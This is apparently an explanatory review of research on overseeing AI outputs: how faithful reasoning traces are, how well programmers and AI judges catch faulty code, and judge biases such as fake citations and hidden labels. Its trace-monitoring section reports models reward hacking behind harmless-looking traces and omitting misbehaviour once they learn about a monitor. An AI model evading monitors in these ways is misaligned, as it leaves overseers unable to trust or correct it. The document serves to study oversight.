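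Users may see less than these figures suggest, because many read only the final answer. A keyword search found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but in only 28.6% of the answers that followed. Keyword searches are crude, and the choice of measure affects the results. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 points apart.

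These rates determine how much a reader can conclude from a trace that doesn't mention a hint. Suppose a model relies on an improper hint in 20% of its answers, and its traces never report using one when it hasn't. If the traces report the hint in a quarter of the answers that rely on one, about 16% of the answers whose traces mention no hint still depend on one, so the reader has learned very little. If they report it in 90% of those answers, the share falls to about 2%. Traces from the most faithful model in Young's tests could therefore be quite informative, at least for hints like these.

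Agents raise a further difficulty because they can receive information in many ways besides the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…*, tested 15 models on questions where the right response was debatable, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each model also received information about the user's preferences, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails or browser history. The information came either in the user's message or through a tool that the model appeared to have called.

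The researchers applied a stricter standard than most earlier tests. Among answers that matched the user's preference, they counted those where the model had written that it would tailor its answer to that preference, not those where it only mentioned the preference. All 15 models stated this intention less often when the information came through a tool than when it came in a message, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between tool and message ranged from 8 to 77 points, depending on the model. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

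Some of the answers may have matched the user's preference by coincidence, so the model had no tailoring to report. Gema and colleagues limited this by excluding questions on which the model took a firm position without being told the preference. But if emails fetched through a tool also influence answers less than a direct statement does, coincidences would make up more of the matches in the email cases, and part of the gap would not reflect a difference in faithfulness. The results also depend on labels from an AI judge. A second judge gave higher rates for every model but reproduced the main findings.

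### Why an unfaithful trace can still help

Despite these results, reasoning traces may still be useful for monitoring AI systems if they usually contain signs of the behaviour the monitor is looking for, even if they don't fully record what happened inside the model. Traces are more likely to contain these signs when the model has to write things down to do the task.

A language model can do only a limited amount of step-by-step computation before it produces each piece of text, so for a long calculation or a complicated plan it may have to write out intermediate results and read them back. It can follow a hint to pick option B without writing anything about why. Hint experiments therefore test traces on tasks where they are least necessary. Puduppully and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Emmons and colleagues, which found that models struggled to evade monitors on tasks that required them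 to reason in text. Puduppully and colleagues' own model with irrelevant traces managed short problems but failed on long ones, which is consistent with long problems requiring written reasoning.

The reply has limits even for difficult tasks, because a monitor cannot always correctly read the text that a model needs. The model trained on scrambled traces depended heavily on what it wrote, but a reader could not have followed all of it. Many harmful acts, such as leaking a password or favouring one supplier over another, also need little reasoning.

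Gema and colleagues directly measured how much the trace helps a monitor. They had two AI models look for answers in which a model had adopted the user's preference, with and without access to the trace. The trace helped the older monitor, GPT-4o-mini, wherever the preference came from. It detectably helped the newer one, GPT-5.6-Luna, only when the preference was in the user's message.

Training can also remove the signs that a monitor relies on. According to Puduppully and colleagues, Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising a model for bad reasoning in its traces led it to write harmless-looking traces while continuing to exploit flaws in its training tasks. In 2026 Haskins and colleagues found that models trained only on documents describing a monitor learned to leave their misbehaviour out of what they wrote. Rewarding reasoning for how it looks has the same problem as rewarding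 answers for how they look. This gives developers a reason not to train models on the appearance of their traces, even if that means leaving some bad reasoning for a monitor to find.

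## How well programmers judge AI-written code by reading it

Code is good for measuring how well people judge AI outputs by reading them, because researchers can usually check whether a judgment was right. Programmers who read short pieces of AI-written code for about two minutes each accepted half of the faulty ones.

That result comes from the experiment behind the first section's example. Kaufman and Murali asked 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers, to judge assertions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written for 26 small functions. Each participant saw ten items, each with a working function, its documentation and an assertion about its result, usually with a comment explaining the assertion. Participants decided whether each assertion was correct and rated their confidence from 0 to 5. An assertion counted as correct if it would never reject a right result.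 Each function had one correct and one incorrect assertion, so a participant who accepted everything would have scored about 50%.

Participants accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and 51.0% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both correct and incorrect assertions, and for both right and wrong judgments. Experience with programming, Python, assertions or language models did not predict accuracy either.

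Kaufman and Murali emphasise that participants recognised correct assertions far more often than incorrect ones. Part of that gap arose because participants tended to accept assertions, calling about 62% of them correct when only half were. This may be a sensible habit, since most code that programmers review at work is presumably correct. The overall accuracy of 61% is more worrying, because guessing would score 50%. A stricter reader would catch more faults but would also reject more correct assertions.

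The models that wrote the assertions are several generations old. Kaufman and Murali expect the results to hold for newer ones because the study tested people. That seems right about how well people read a given assertion, but newer models may make mistakes that are easier or harder to see. The researchers also kept only functions for which a model had produced a logical mistake, and left out trivial or very long assertions. The 51% is therefore a false acceptance rate for fairly plausible mistakes in short code.

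### What a verdict of "correct" is worth

Participants judged 73.9% of correct assertions to be correct, but also 51.0% of incorrect ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.45. If 80% of a model's assertions are correct, one that a participant approves has an 85% chance of being correct, and one that a participant rejects still has a 68% chance. The ratio is close to the 1.4 for people who read reasoning traces in Palod and colleagues' experiment, although they judged answers to science problems.

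A second reader's approval would raise the 80% to 89% if the two readers' mistakes were independent, but some faults fooled nearly everyone. The table shows five functions that Kaufman and Murali picked for a follow-up study. They picked three because participants did much better on one version of the assertion than on the other, and two because participants did about equally well on both. The likelihood ratios are calculated from the published percentages, each of which is probably based on only 10 to 20 answers.

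| Function | Correct assertion accepted | Incorrect assertion accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| `common` | 92.3% | 90.0% | 1.03 |
| `has_close_elements` | 76.9% | 82.4% | 0.93 |
| `match_parens` | 18.2% | 17.6% | 1.03 |
| `choose_num` | 61.1% | 40.0% | 1.5 |
| `any_int` | 82.4% | 25.0% | 3.3 |
| All 26 functions | 73.9% | 51.0% | 1.45 |

On the first three functions, a participant's approval of an assertion did not indicate whether it was correct. Participants accepted nearly every assertion about `common` and rejected nearly every assertion about `match_parens`, without being able to tell the correct assertion from the faulty one for either function.

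### Faults that survive a careful reading

The function `common` takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without duplicates. This is the incorrect assertion that 90% of participants accepted, with comments added here:

```python
assert ret == sorted([
    value for value in l1        # go through the first list
    if value in l2               # keep what is also in the second
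    and ret.count(value) == 1    # and occurs once in the result
])
```

Suppose the lists are [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4]. The correct result is [1]. The assertion loops through the first list and keeps both 1s, because 1 occurs exactly once in the result. It then compares [1] with [1, 1] and raises an error.

`count(value) == 1` counts in the wrong list, but a reader who is ticking off requirements has no reason to notice. The code seems to include everything the documentation asks for: `sorted` matches "sorted", `value in l2` matches "common", and `count(value) == 1` looks like the check for duplicates.

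The follow-up study suggests that many programmers read this way. Ten developers thought aloud as they judged assertions for the five functions in the table, and they often compared the parts of an assertion with the parts of the documentation. This worked well when the assertion left out a requirement. One participant saw at once that the faulty assertion for `any_int` never required the numbers to be integers. In Park and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, omissions were the hardest faults to notice. This may be because programmers could check the assertion against the documentation, whereas readers of moral reasoning had to think of the missing step themselves. The comparison helps less when a requirement has a matching line of code that does the wrong thing.

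Working through an example would expose the fault in `common`, but the developers usually looked for a counterexample only when they already suspected a mistake. They used one in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion incorrect, and in 14 of those 18 they were confirming a suspicion. A reader who finds nothing suspicious may therefore never try an example. Participants in the main experiment took an average of 123 seconds when they caught a faulty assertion and 97 seconds when they missed it. Hasty reading may have caused some of the misses, but the difference could also reflect the time needed to confirm a fault.

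Developers were wrong more often when they relied on intuition. They used it at least partly in 12 of the 50 judgements and got 7 of those wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. They may have used intuition when an assertion was hard to follow, in which case the difficulty would explain some of the errors.

The ten developers were right 78% of the time. Participants in the main experiment would have scored about 56% on the same mix of assertions, judging by their results on those five functions. Explaining a verdict aloud may make people more careful. Ten people are too few to establish this, and every assertion they saw had an accurate comment, but it would be easy to test.

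### Comments that reassure without helping

Kaufman and Murali originally planned to study comments, and had registered a prediction that good ones would help. They tested comments that described the assertion exactly, three kinds of flawed comment, and no comment. One flawed kind, which they call under-specified, leaves out something the assertion checks. For the correct assertion about `common`, the under-specified comment mentioned that the result was sorted and contained shared elements, but not that the elements had to be unique.

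Even exact comments did not detectably improve accuracy. Under-specified comments made people less accurate than exact comments did (p = 0.037) and more confident than no comments did (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5, p = 0.005). Accuracy was lower with under-specified comments than with none (54.3% against 62.7%), but Kaufman and Murali describe that difference only as anecdotal. They did not correct for multiple comparisons, so the loss of accuracy needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, though the rise in confidence is better supported.

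Comments may also affect whether people use code. In an online experiment, Li, Treude and Turel (2025, *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*) showed 173 programmers AI-generated solutions to a programming problem, with or without AI-generated comments. They measured adoption by how closely participants' submitted code resembled the AI's solution. Comments affected adoption at every level of expertise, and Kaufman and Murali cite the study as evidence that comments increase it. If comments encourage people to use code without helping them judge it, they will encourage the use of wrong code as well as right code.

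### Surface plausibility

Programmers who review AI-written code at work describe similar problems. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, sampled 3,100 engineering articles and Reddit threads and used language models to label what people said in them. They used those labels to build a theory of how coding agents affect code review. The theory includes "surface plausibility", which means that AI-written code often looks clean and seems to follow the habits of experienced programmers in that language.

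Practitioners say this hides defects in two ways. Reviewers relax, or as one practitioner put it, "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Defects are also harder to see because the surrounding code, and sometimes the faulty line itself, resembles correct code. More attention would solve the first problem but only part of the second. The participants who accepted the faulty assertion about `common` were looking for mistakes and had all its code in front of them.

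These accounts are opinions. Agarwal and colleagues did not measure how polished the code was or how many defects reviewers missed, and they present their theory as claims for others to test. They warn that people who write about AI tools online include vendors and enthusiastic early users, and that AI may have written some of the documents.

The same practitioners also blame the amount of code. Agents can produce changes faster than people can read them, and a reviewer with a long queue may skim whether the code is polished or not. The effects of polish and volume can't be separated from these accounts alone. Kaufman and Murali's participants had only ten short items and still accepted half of the faulty assertions, so people can miss mistakes even without a heavy workload. But Kaufman and Murali did not vary how tidy the code was. To measure how much harm polish does, researchers could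 put the same defect into tidy and untidy versions of a program and compare how often reviewers find it.

In an experiment reported in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers to review a set of changes, including a proposed revision that they could accept or reject. Developers shown complex code accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often than those shown simple code. Kaufman and Murali's incorrect assertions were also slightly more complex than the correct ones, but complexity did not explain why people judged them less accurately. The two results are compatible because the assertions were all short and differed little in complexity.

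### Whether anyone reviews the code

Until recently, many changes written by coding agents received no human review. Agarwal and colleagues examined pull requests, which are changes submitted for review before being merged into a project, in a sample of public GitHub projects. In mid-2025, more than 50% of the merged pull requests written by agents had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for changes written by people.

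This looks like growing caution, but Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Yu and colleagues that followed individual reviewers and found that they approved more agent-written changes over time and commented less. Both trends could be real, since projects may have started to review more of the changes while each reviewer became less thorough. Fewer comments could also mean that the agents' code had improved.

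The number of reviews is a poor measure of oversight, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose reviewers catch 49% of the faulty changes they review, the rate at which Kaufman and Murali's participants caught faulty assertions. Raising the share of changes reviewed from 50% to 86% would then raise the share of faulty changes caught from about 25% to 42%. But if reviewers also became less careful and caught only 28% of the faulty changes they reviewed, the gain would disappear. The participants judged assertions rather than pull requests, so the actual rates could be quite different.

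The result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent, and the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

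Both choices have some merit. The developer did not write the code, so they may notice mistakes that people tend to miss in their own work. But they also gave the agent its instructions, and are badly placed to notice if those instructions were wrong. For example, a developer who misunderstood the pay rules could compare a change to a payroll program with their request, find that they match, and approve a mistake.

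Other measures of review effort conflict too. Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agent-written pull requests than of human-written ones. But Zhong and colleagues analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code, as cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). The extra rounds could mean that people reviewed the code more closely or that it needed more corrections.

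### Stated standards and measured performance

Reviewers say they are careful with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper that appears to use the same survey, reports how 239 practitioners in 31 countries answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Of the practitioners, 64.9% said they started with less trust in the AI-written ones. When asked directly, 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written pull requests, 27.6% about the same and 11.3% less. The table shows some of the differences.

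| What respondents said they do | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block the change if they cannot verify part of it in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve it and record the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Run or inspect tests when checking difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
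| Rewrite some of the difficult logic themselves | 11.1% | 20.5% |

Of the 158 respondents who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 29% mentioned code that looked right but was wrong. Others said the tests and explanations that came with AI-written code could be shallow or overconfident, which may be why fewer of them accepted tests as sufficient.

Respondents most often chose their own reasoning as the standard for judging AI-written code. Kaufman and Murali measured a similar ability, and their participants did little better than chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the respondents, because actually reasoning through all the critical cases is more demanding than comparing an assertion with its documentation. For example, anyone who tried the critical case [1, 1, 2] on `common` would find the fault. But a reviewer who has missed a case will usually believe they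 have covered them all. A reviewer who distrusts the supplied tests could write a few of their own, or ask for a stronger test suite, before relying on reading the code.

The survey records what people say, and Rahman and colleagues state that they did not observe any reviews. The question about human-written changes always came first, with the question about AI-written changes on the same page, which may have encouraged respondents to contrast the two. Respondents may also have had very different changes in mind for each question, such as a trusted colleague's bug fix and a stranger's large AI-generated rewrite.

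Singh and colleagues removed those differences in their experiment. Besides varying complexity, they labelled the proposed revision as either a person's or an AI's. The label had no statistically supported effect on whether developers accepted correct or incorrect revisions. Labels may still matter, since two smaller experiments that Rahman and colleagues describe did find effects. In one, 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when the label named a machine as the author, though the machine was a repair tool that predated language models. In the other, 28 participants checked code more and performed better when they knew that a language model had written it.

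Still, if 61% of reviewers really demanded more evidence whenever they saw an AI label, a difference might well have appeared among 385 developers. One likely explanation is that the extra caution depends on things a label leaves out, such as an unfamiliar author, a very large change or the lack of anyone to answer questions. Reviewers may also be less strict than they believe. Neither study measured both the stated standards and the performance of the same people, so the size of any gap is unknown.

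Programmers' confidence has been a poor guide to whether their code is secure for some time. According to Rahman and colleagues, a 2023 study by Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more confident that it was secure. The 47 participants were writing code rather than reviewing it, and their assistant was far weaker than current ones, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

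### Under-trust

Under-trust means relying on an output less than its reliability warrants. It gets less attention than over-trust, perhaps because a defect that reaches users is easier to see than a useful change that someone rejected. Kaufman and Murali's participants rejected 26.1% of the correct assertions, including 82% of those for `match_parens`.

How much such mistakes matter depends on how good the code is. The next table applies the participants' error rates to 1,000 outputs.

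| Correct outputs | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Correct outputs lost per fault caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 245 | 131 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 98 | 209 | 2.1 |
| 95% | 25 | 248 | 10 |

A reviewer whose habits suited a weak model may therefore reject a lot of good work from a strong one. Those habits can still be worthwhile if accepting one fault would do more than ten times as much harm as losing one good contribution, as it might in code that handles payments.

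The survey cannot show whether the 61.1% who demand more evidence are under-trusting AI-written code. Their higher standard is reasonable if the agents' changes they review contain more faults than colleagues' changes or come with weaker tests. Rahman and colleagues warn against demanding extra checks from every AI-written change regardless of the evidence already supplied, which could waste reviewers' effort and penalise people who had validated their work properly.

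AI-generated contributions may make it harder for newcomers to get their code merged. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites Afroz and colleagues' study of 294 software projects, in which the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than the researchers estimated it would have been without AI-generated contributions. The quality of submissions could have fallen, or reviewers could have become warier of strangers. If wariness contributed to the lower merge rate, reviewers probably rejected some sound contributions.

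Practitioners worry about trusting AI-written code too little and about trusting it too much. Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, held a workshop in which 17 people listed the difficulties of reviewing AI-written changes that span several files. Problems of trust received 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous". The researchers sorted the notes by topic and found five about a lack of trust and two about too much of it. One complaint was that a model presents all its code in the same way, even when some parts are much less certain than others, so reviewers can't tell which parts to check most carefully.

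The researchers designed a review tool that marks risky lines and files, and 63% of the 43 people who watched a demonstration expected it to reduce their effort. They did not test whether it helped anyone find more faults or wrongly reject good code less often. To mark the right lines, the tool would need a way to tell risky code from safe code. If it relied on another AI model for this, the reviewer would also have to know how far to trust that model's warnings.

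Reviewers can reduce the harm from under-trust by testing code that looks suspicious before they reject it. Every correct assertion that Kaufman and Murali's participants rejected would have passed a test on valid inputs and results. Such a test takes little work for a short function, and it would have led participants to keep the correct assertions while exposing some of the incorrect ones. It would not have caught the incorrect assertions that participants accepted, because reviewers who test only what looks suspicious would not have tested those.

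## How AI reviewers are swayed by appearance

To keep up with the volume of AI-written code, some teams have a second model review each change before merging it. Developers also use AI reviewers to grade chatbots' answers and to select training data. In the usual method, known as LLM-as-a-judge, the model is given a prompt with the original request, one or more outputs and the grading criteria. It replies in a format that software can read, such as a score, "pass" or "fail", or the letter of the better answer. Some judges reason before they answer, and some give a short explanation afterwards. Unless the developer also provides tools, a judge can only read what is in the prompt.

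### How a bias test works

Suppose an AI judge compares two answers about why bread goes stale and picks the better one. A researcher then adds a reference to a made-up book to the worse answer, changes nothing else, and asks again. If the judge now prefers the worse answer, the reference probably changed its verdict. Repeating this with many pairs shows what share of verdicts a fake reference can change. The same method works for length, tone, the order of the answers, or a label saying who wrote them.

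In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested four language models this way, using altered answers from an earlier benchmark called CALM. The table shows how many verdicts changed.

| Judge | Worse answer cites a book | Worse answer cites a web address | Worse answer made longer | Better answer made angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 31% | 28% | 6% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 33% | 32% | 3% | 91% |
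| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 29% | 30% | 3% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 31% | 27% | 3% | 91% |

Fake citations changed roughly 30% of each judge's verdicts, and having the judges reason first made little difference. Some changes could have been improvements, if a judge that had wrongly preferred the worse answer became suspicious of its citation. But Opus judged 89% of the unaltered pairs correctly. If it was similarly accurate on the citation pairs before the citations were added, at most 11 percentage points of its 31% changed verdicts were improvements, so the fake citations turned at least 20% of its verdicts from right to wrong. A real citation would be some reason to trust an answer, but these judges couldn't look up citations to check whether they were real.

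The effect of an angry tone is harder to interpret. The prompt told judges to put correctness first and helpfulness third, and two AI auditors found that nearly all the rewrites preserved the answer's substance. But if both answers were correct, a judge could reasonably prefer the calmer one.

Longer answers changed few verdicts here, but length and style mattered more in another benchmark. Haiku's accuracy was 19 points lower when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one than when the right answer was, and GPT-5.6 without reasoning had a gap of 11 points. Subramanian found that a reference answer could remove this effect. Jev, a model that returns probabilities without writing any text, had a gap of 13 points when it chose between two answers. The gap disappeared when Jev only had to check whether each answer's conclusion matched a reference written by GPT-5.6. This method depends on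 the reference being right, and it worked poorly on tasks without a single correct answer.

The judges were much better at resisting an obvious trick. When a wrong answer ended with a note to the evaluator claiming that someone had verified it, the four models in the table reversed at most 2.3% of their correct verdicts. Haiku's accuracy even rose from 75% to 88%, perhaps because it treated the note as a reason for suspicion. Of the 14 models that, like Jev, return only probabilities, nine reversed between 17% and 49% of their correct verdicts. All the judges were instructed to ignore claims about grading, so the test doesn't show how they would have done without that instruction.

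### Labels that judges don't mention

A judge's explanation may not reveal what swayed it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six judges to choose the better answer in 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts, and to give a reason. They attached invented labels to the answers in each pair, then swapped the labels.

Labels that dated one answer to 1950 and the other to 2025 shifted GPT-4o's choices on factual questions by 30 percentage points towards the answer dated 2025. It never mentioned the dates in its reasons. For creative writing, the shift ranged from 9 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 71 for Claude 3 Haiku, and four of the six AI judges never mentioned the dates. Labels saying who wrote each answer had smaller effects, such as 6 points for GPT-4o on factual questions. The judges tended to favour answers attributed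 to an expert, then an ordinary person, then a language model, then an unknown author. They mentioned these labels in at most 2% of their reasons.

The date of a factual answer can be relevant, since an explanation from 1950 could be out of date. But a judge that used the date for this reason could have said so, as Gemma 3 and Qwen3 often did on the factual questions. The paper describes its measure as the share of verdicts that change, but its results for dates are net shifts, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out, so the true share may be higher. All six judges are now old, so the figures may not hold for current models.

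AI judges may be less swayed by labels if they record their evidence before scoring. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small models to judge pairs of summaries that said the same thing in different words. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older technique. The labels were swapped at first, and the judges were then shown the correct ones. The judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after the correction when they had given just a verdict and a reason, but 5% to 22% when they had to write notes with quotations and then score the summaries using only those notes.

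Giving the judges a list of criteria without fixing the evidence first did not have this benefit, and it made them more likely than the simple method to favour a summary that the researchers had padded or reworded more confidently. The note-taking judges also declared far more ties, which was correct for these summaries but might be less useful when one output is better. The study reports no confidence intervals, and its models had only seven to nine billion parameters.

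### Whether judges notice the change that matters

A judge that gave every output the same score would pass all these bias tests, but a good reviewer also has to change its verdict when the content changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges for both bias and response to changes in content by asking them whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence.

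In the invented claim "The drug may lower blood pressure in adults over 60," removing "over 60" widens the scope, and changing "may lower" to "lowers" makes the claim stronger. Either change could turn a justified claim into an exaggeration. The researchers made many edits like these, as well as edits to formatting, word order and formality that should not affect the verdict. Three people decided whether each edit had changed how much the sentence claimed.

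On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56% of the meaningful edits and the worst detected 9%. All seven were worse at detecting edits that made a claim stronger than edits that made it broader. They detected only 21% of the edits that removed a hedge such as "may", leaving a claim stronger than the evidence supported.

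These averages depend on how the researchers turned the judges' scores into verdicts. They chose cut-offs that kept each judge's verdict the same after at least 90% of harmless edits. More sensitive cut-offs would have changed the verdict after more meaningful edits, but also after more harmless ones. At the chosen settings, a changed verdict was almost six times as common after a meaningful edit as after a harmless one, so it was quite informative. An unchanged verdict was weak evidence that the meaning had stayed the same, because it was only 1.4 times as common after a harmless edit as after a meaningful one.

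Developers often check an AI judge by measuring how well it agrees with labelled examples, but a judge can do better than chance on such a test by looking at appearance, without understanding the answers. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs to predict the labels in four public datasets from surface features alone. The programs picked the preferred answer in 55% to 67% of pairs, where guessing would score 50%. In one dataset, always choosing the shorter answer was right 60% of the time.

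### AI reviewers with tools

A code reviewer that can run tests doesn't have to rely only on reading the code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on the same 90 patches, which AI agents had written to resolve reported issues in Django, a framework for building websites. The models could read the project's code, run commands and write their own tests, but had no internet access. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before answering.

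All 90 patches had passed an ordinary test suite. The researchers classed 35 as correct and 55 as wrong, nearly all because they failed a stronger suite.

| Model | False acceptance rate (low / medium / high effort) | False rejection rate (low / medium / high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% / 47% / 45% | 6% / 6% / 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% / 60% / 49% | 6% / 9% / 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% / 64% / 51% | 6% / 20% / 11% |

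Every model accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low effort, although the difference for Sonnet narrowly missed the study's threshold for statistical support. The models still accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches at every setting.

The reviewers' rejections were much more informative than their approvals. At high effort, Opus was 9.5 times as likely to reject a wrong patch as a correct one, but only about twice as likely to approve a correct patch as a wrong one. The researchers estimate that 83% of Django patches that pass the ordinary tests are correct. If incoming patches were correct at that rate, 91% of the patches Opus approved would be correct.

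Opus seems to have approved some patches based on their appearance. At low effort, it gave 18 verdicts without any reasoning and approved all 18 patches, six of which were wrong. It also accepted 71% of wrong patches when its reasoning drew on a memory of the official fix, compared with 46% otherwise. It may have approved these patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, but the issues it remembered could also have been harder to review.

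Many of the false acceptances had little to do with appearance. Across all settings, the models accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews they described the defect that made the patch wrong. They may have accepted these patches because they thought the issue did not require fixing the defect.

The reviewers may sometimes have been right to accept patches classed as wrong. Of the 55 such patches, 32 failed a test of behaviour that the issue may not have required. Excluding those 32, Opus accepted 8 of the remaining 23 at high effort (35%) and 13 at low effort (57%), and the benefit of extra effort was no longer statistically supported for any model. The issue clearly required the tested behaviour for only six patches, and Opus accepted one of them at high effort. The 45% figure therefore probably overstates how often Opus approved clear mistakes, but the samples are too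 small to show by how much. These results also depend on how a single AI model classified the patches after the main results were known.

The researchers preregistered only the Opus part of the study, so the results for Sonnet and Haiku are exploratory. They also corrected 11 labels after collecting the data. Under the original labels, Opus's false acceptance rate at high effort was 55%. Shen and Zhang have an interest in the subject because they work for Trust My Bot, which develops a tool that has an AI model review code before it is accepted, though the results are unfavorable to such tools.

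### Reviewing the reviewer's comments

An AI reviewer's comments also need checking, because a confident comment about a bug that doesn't exist can lead a developer to break working code. *CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recognise incorrect comments. It has 1,199 comments on real code changes, of which 435 are wrong. Only 65 of those were genuine reviewer mistakes. The researchers made the other 370 by altering correct comments, for example by changing "not used" to "used", naming a different function or attaching the comment to another part of the code.

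They also trained a judge called Sentinel to look for evidence in the project before deciding. During training, a stronger model that knew the right verdict suggested better next steps. In one example, a comment called an import unused, and the judge could not find the import in the project's files. The stronger model suggested looking at the proposed change, which added the import.

The table gives results for 359 comments not used in training. The last row and the balanced accuracy figures are calculated from the published results.

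| Judge | Accuracy | Wrong comments accepted | Correct comments rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 76.6% | 62.3% | 1.3% | 68.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 70.5% | 79.2% | 1.3% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.1% | 88.5% | 1.3% | 55.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.5% | 90.8% | 2.6% | 53.3% |
| Sentinel's base model | 56.8% | 97.7% | 12.2% | 45.0% |
| Accepts everything | 63.8% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

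Sentinel was about 20 points more accurate than the model it started from, but that model did worse than accepting every comment would have. Sentinel still accepted 62% of the wrong comments. The scoring was also lenient, because a judge got credit for explicitly correcting a comment's mistake even if its final verdict was wrong.

All the models could search the project, so access to evidence was not enough. Training them to use that evidence seems to have helped. However, Sentinel's training data contained the same kinds of artificial alterations as the test, so part of its improvement may have come from learning to recognise those alterations. Testing it on a larger set of genuine mistakes would show how much of the improvement carries over to them.

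### Whether a second reviewer helps

If one AI reviewer misses nearly half of the wrong patches, adding another seems an obvious remedy. How much it helps depends on whether the two miss the same ones. Shen and colleagues compared Opus at medium effort with Haiku at high effort on the 55 wrong patches:

| | Haiku rejects | Haiku accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus rejects | 22 | 7 |
| Opus accepts | 5 | 21 |

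Opus alone accepted 26 of the wrong patches (47%). A team that merged only patches accepted by both Opus and Haiku would still merge 21 of them (38%). If the two models' mistakes had been independent, it would merge about 13 (24%). Haiku rejected 49% of all the wrong patches but only 19% of those Opus had missed. Adding the second review would also increase the number of correct patches rejected from 2 of 35 to between 4 and 6.

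Running the same model again may add even less. When Opus reviewed 20 of the patches a second time at high effort, none of its verdicts changed.

The overlap between Opus and Haiku may have at least two explanations besides a shared bias toward good-looking code. The models come from the same company and may have learned similar habits. They may also have reasonably agreed that some patches met every requirement in the issue, in which case part of the overlap comes from a problem with the labels.

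Models from different companies might overlap less in what they miss, but they can still share weaknesses. Chen and colleagues' seven judges, each from a different company, were all worse at noticing when a claim had been made stronger than when it had been made broader. They tended to miss the same kind of change, though not necessarily in the same sentences.

It isn't known whether people and AI reviewers miss the same mistakes. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study accepted 51% of faulty assertions, which is similar to the rates for Claude 5.5 at high effort, but the two groups may have been fooled by different items. People and models may share some blind spots because models learn from human writing and often from human preferences. They may also differ, because a model can run dozens of tests, while a human colleague may know what the person who reported a bug wanted.

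Having both a person and an AI review code helps less if they miss the same wrong patches. Suppose a person misses 51% of wrong patches and an AI reviewer misses 45%. Together they would miss 23% if their mistakes were independent, but 45% if the person also missed every wrong patch the AI missed. A person who sees the AI's approval before looking at the code may also check less carefully, which would increase the overlap.

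A team can measure this by giving both reviewers the same patches with known faults, without showing either one the other's verdict. The most useful figure is the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches. This share can be much lower than the second reviewer's overall detection rate, as in Haiku's results.

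## Why looking safe is weaker evidence than looking correct

Reviewers who call an output correct can often point to something they saw, such as a right total or a passed test. Reviewers who call an output safe often have only the fact that they saw nothing wrong. Their reasoning is an argument from absence of evidence:

1. If this output were harmful, the inspection would probably have revealed it.
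2. The inspection revealed nothing.
3. So the output is probably safe.

Concluding that something is absent because you don't see it depends on a premise people rarely state, that you would see it if it were there. Someone who sees no milk in a fridge can conclude that there is none, because a carton is hard to miss, but they can't conclude that the fridge is clean because they see no bacteria.

Suppose an inspection never flags a safe output. If it detects 90% of harmful outputs, then all safe outputs and 10% of harmful ones look clean, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of safety. If it detects half of harmful outputs, the ratio is 2. If it detects none, the ratio is 1, and a clean result is no evidence of safety.

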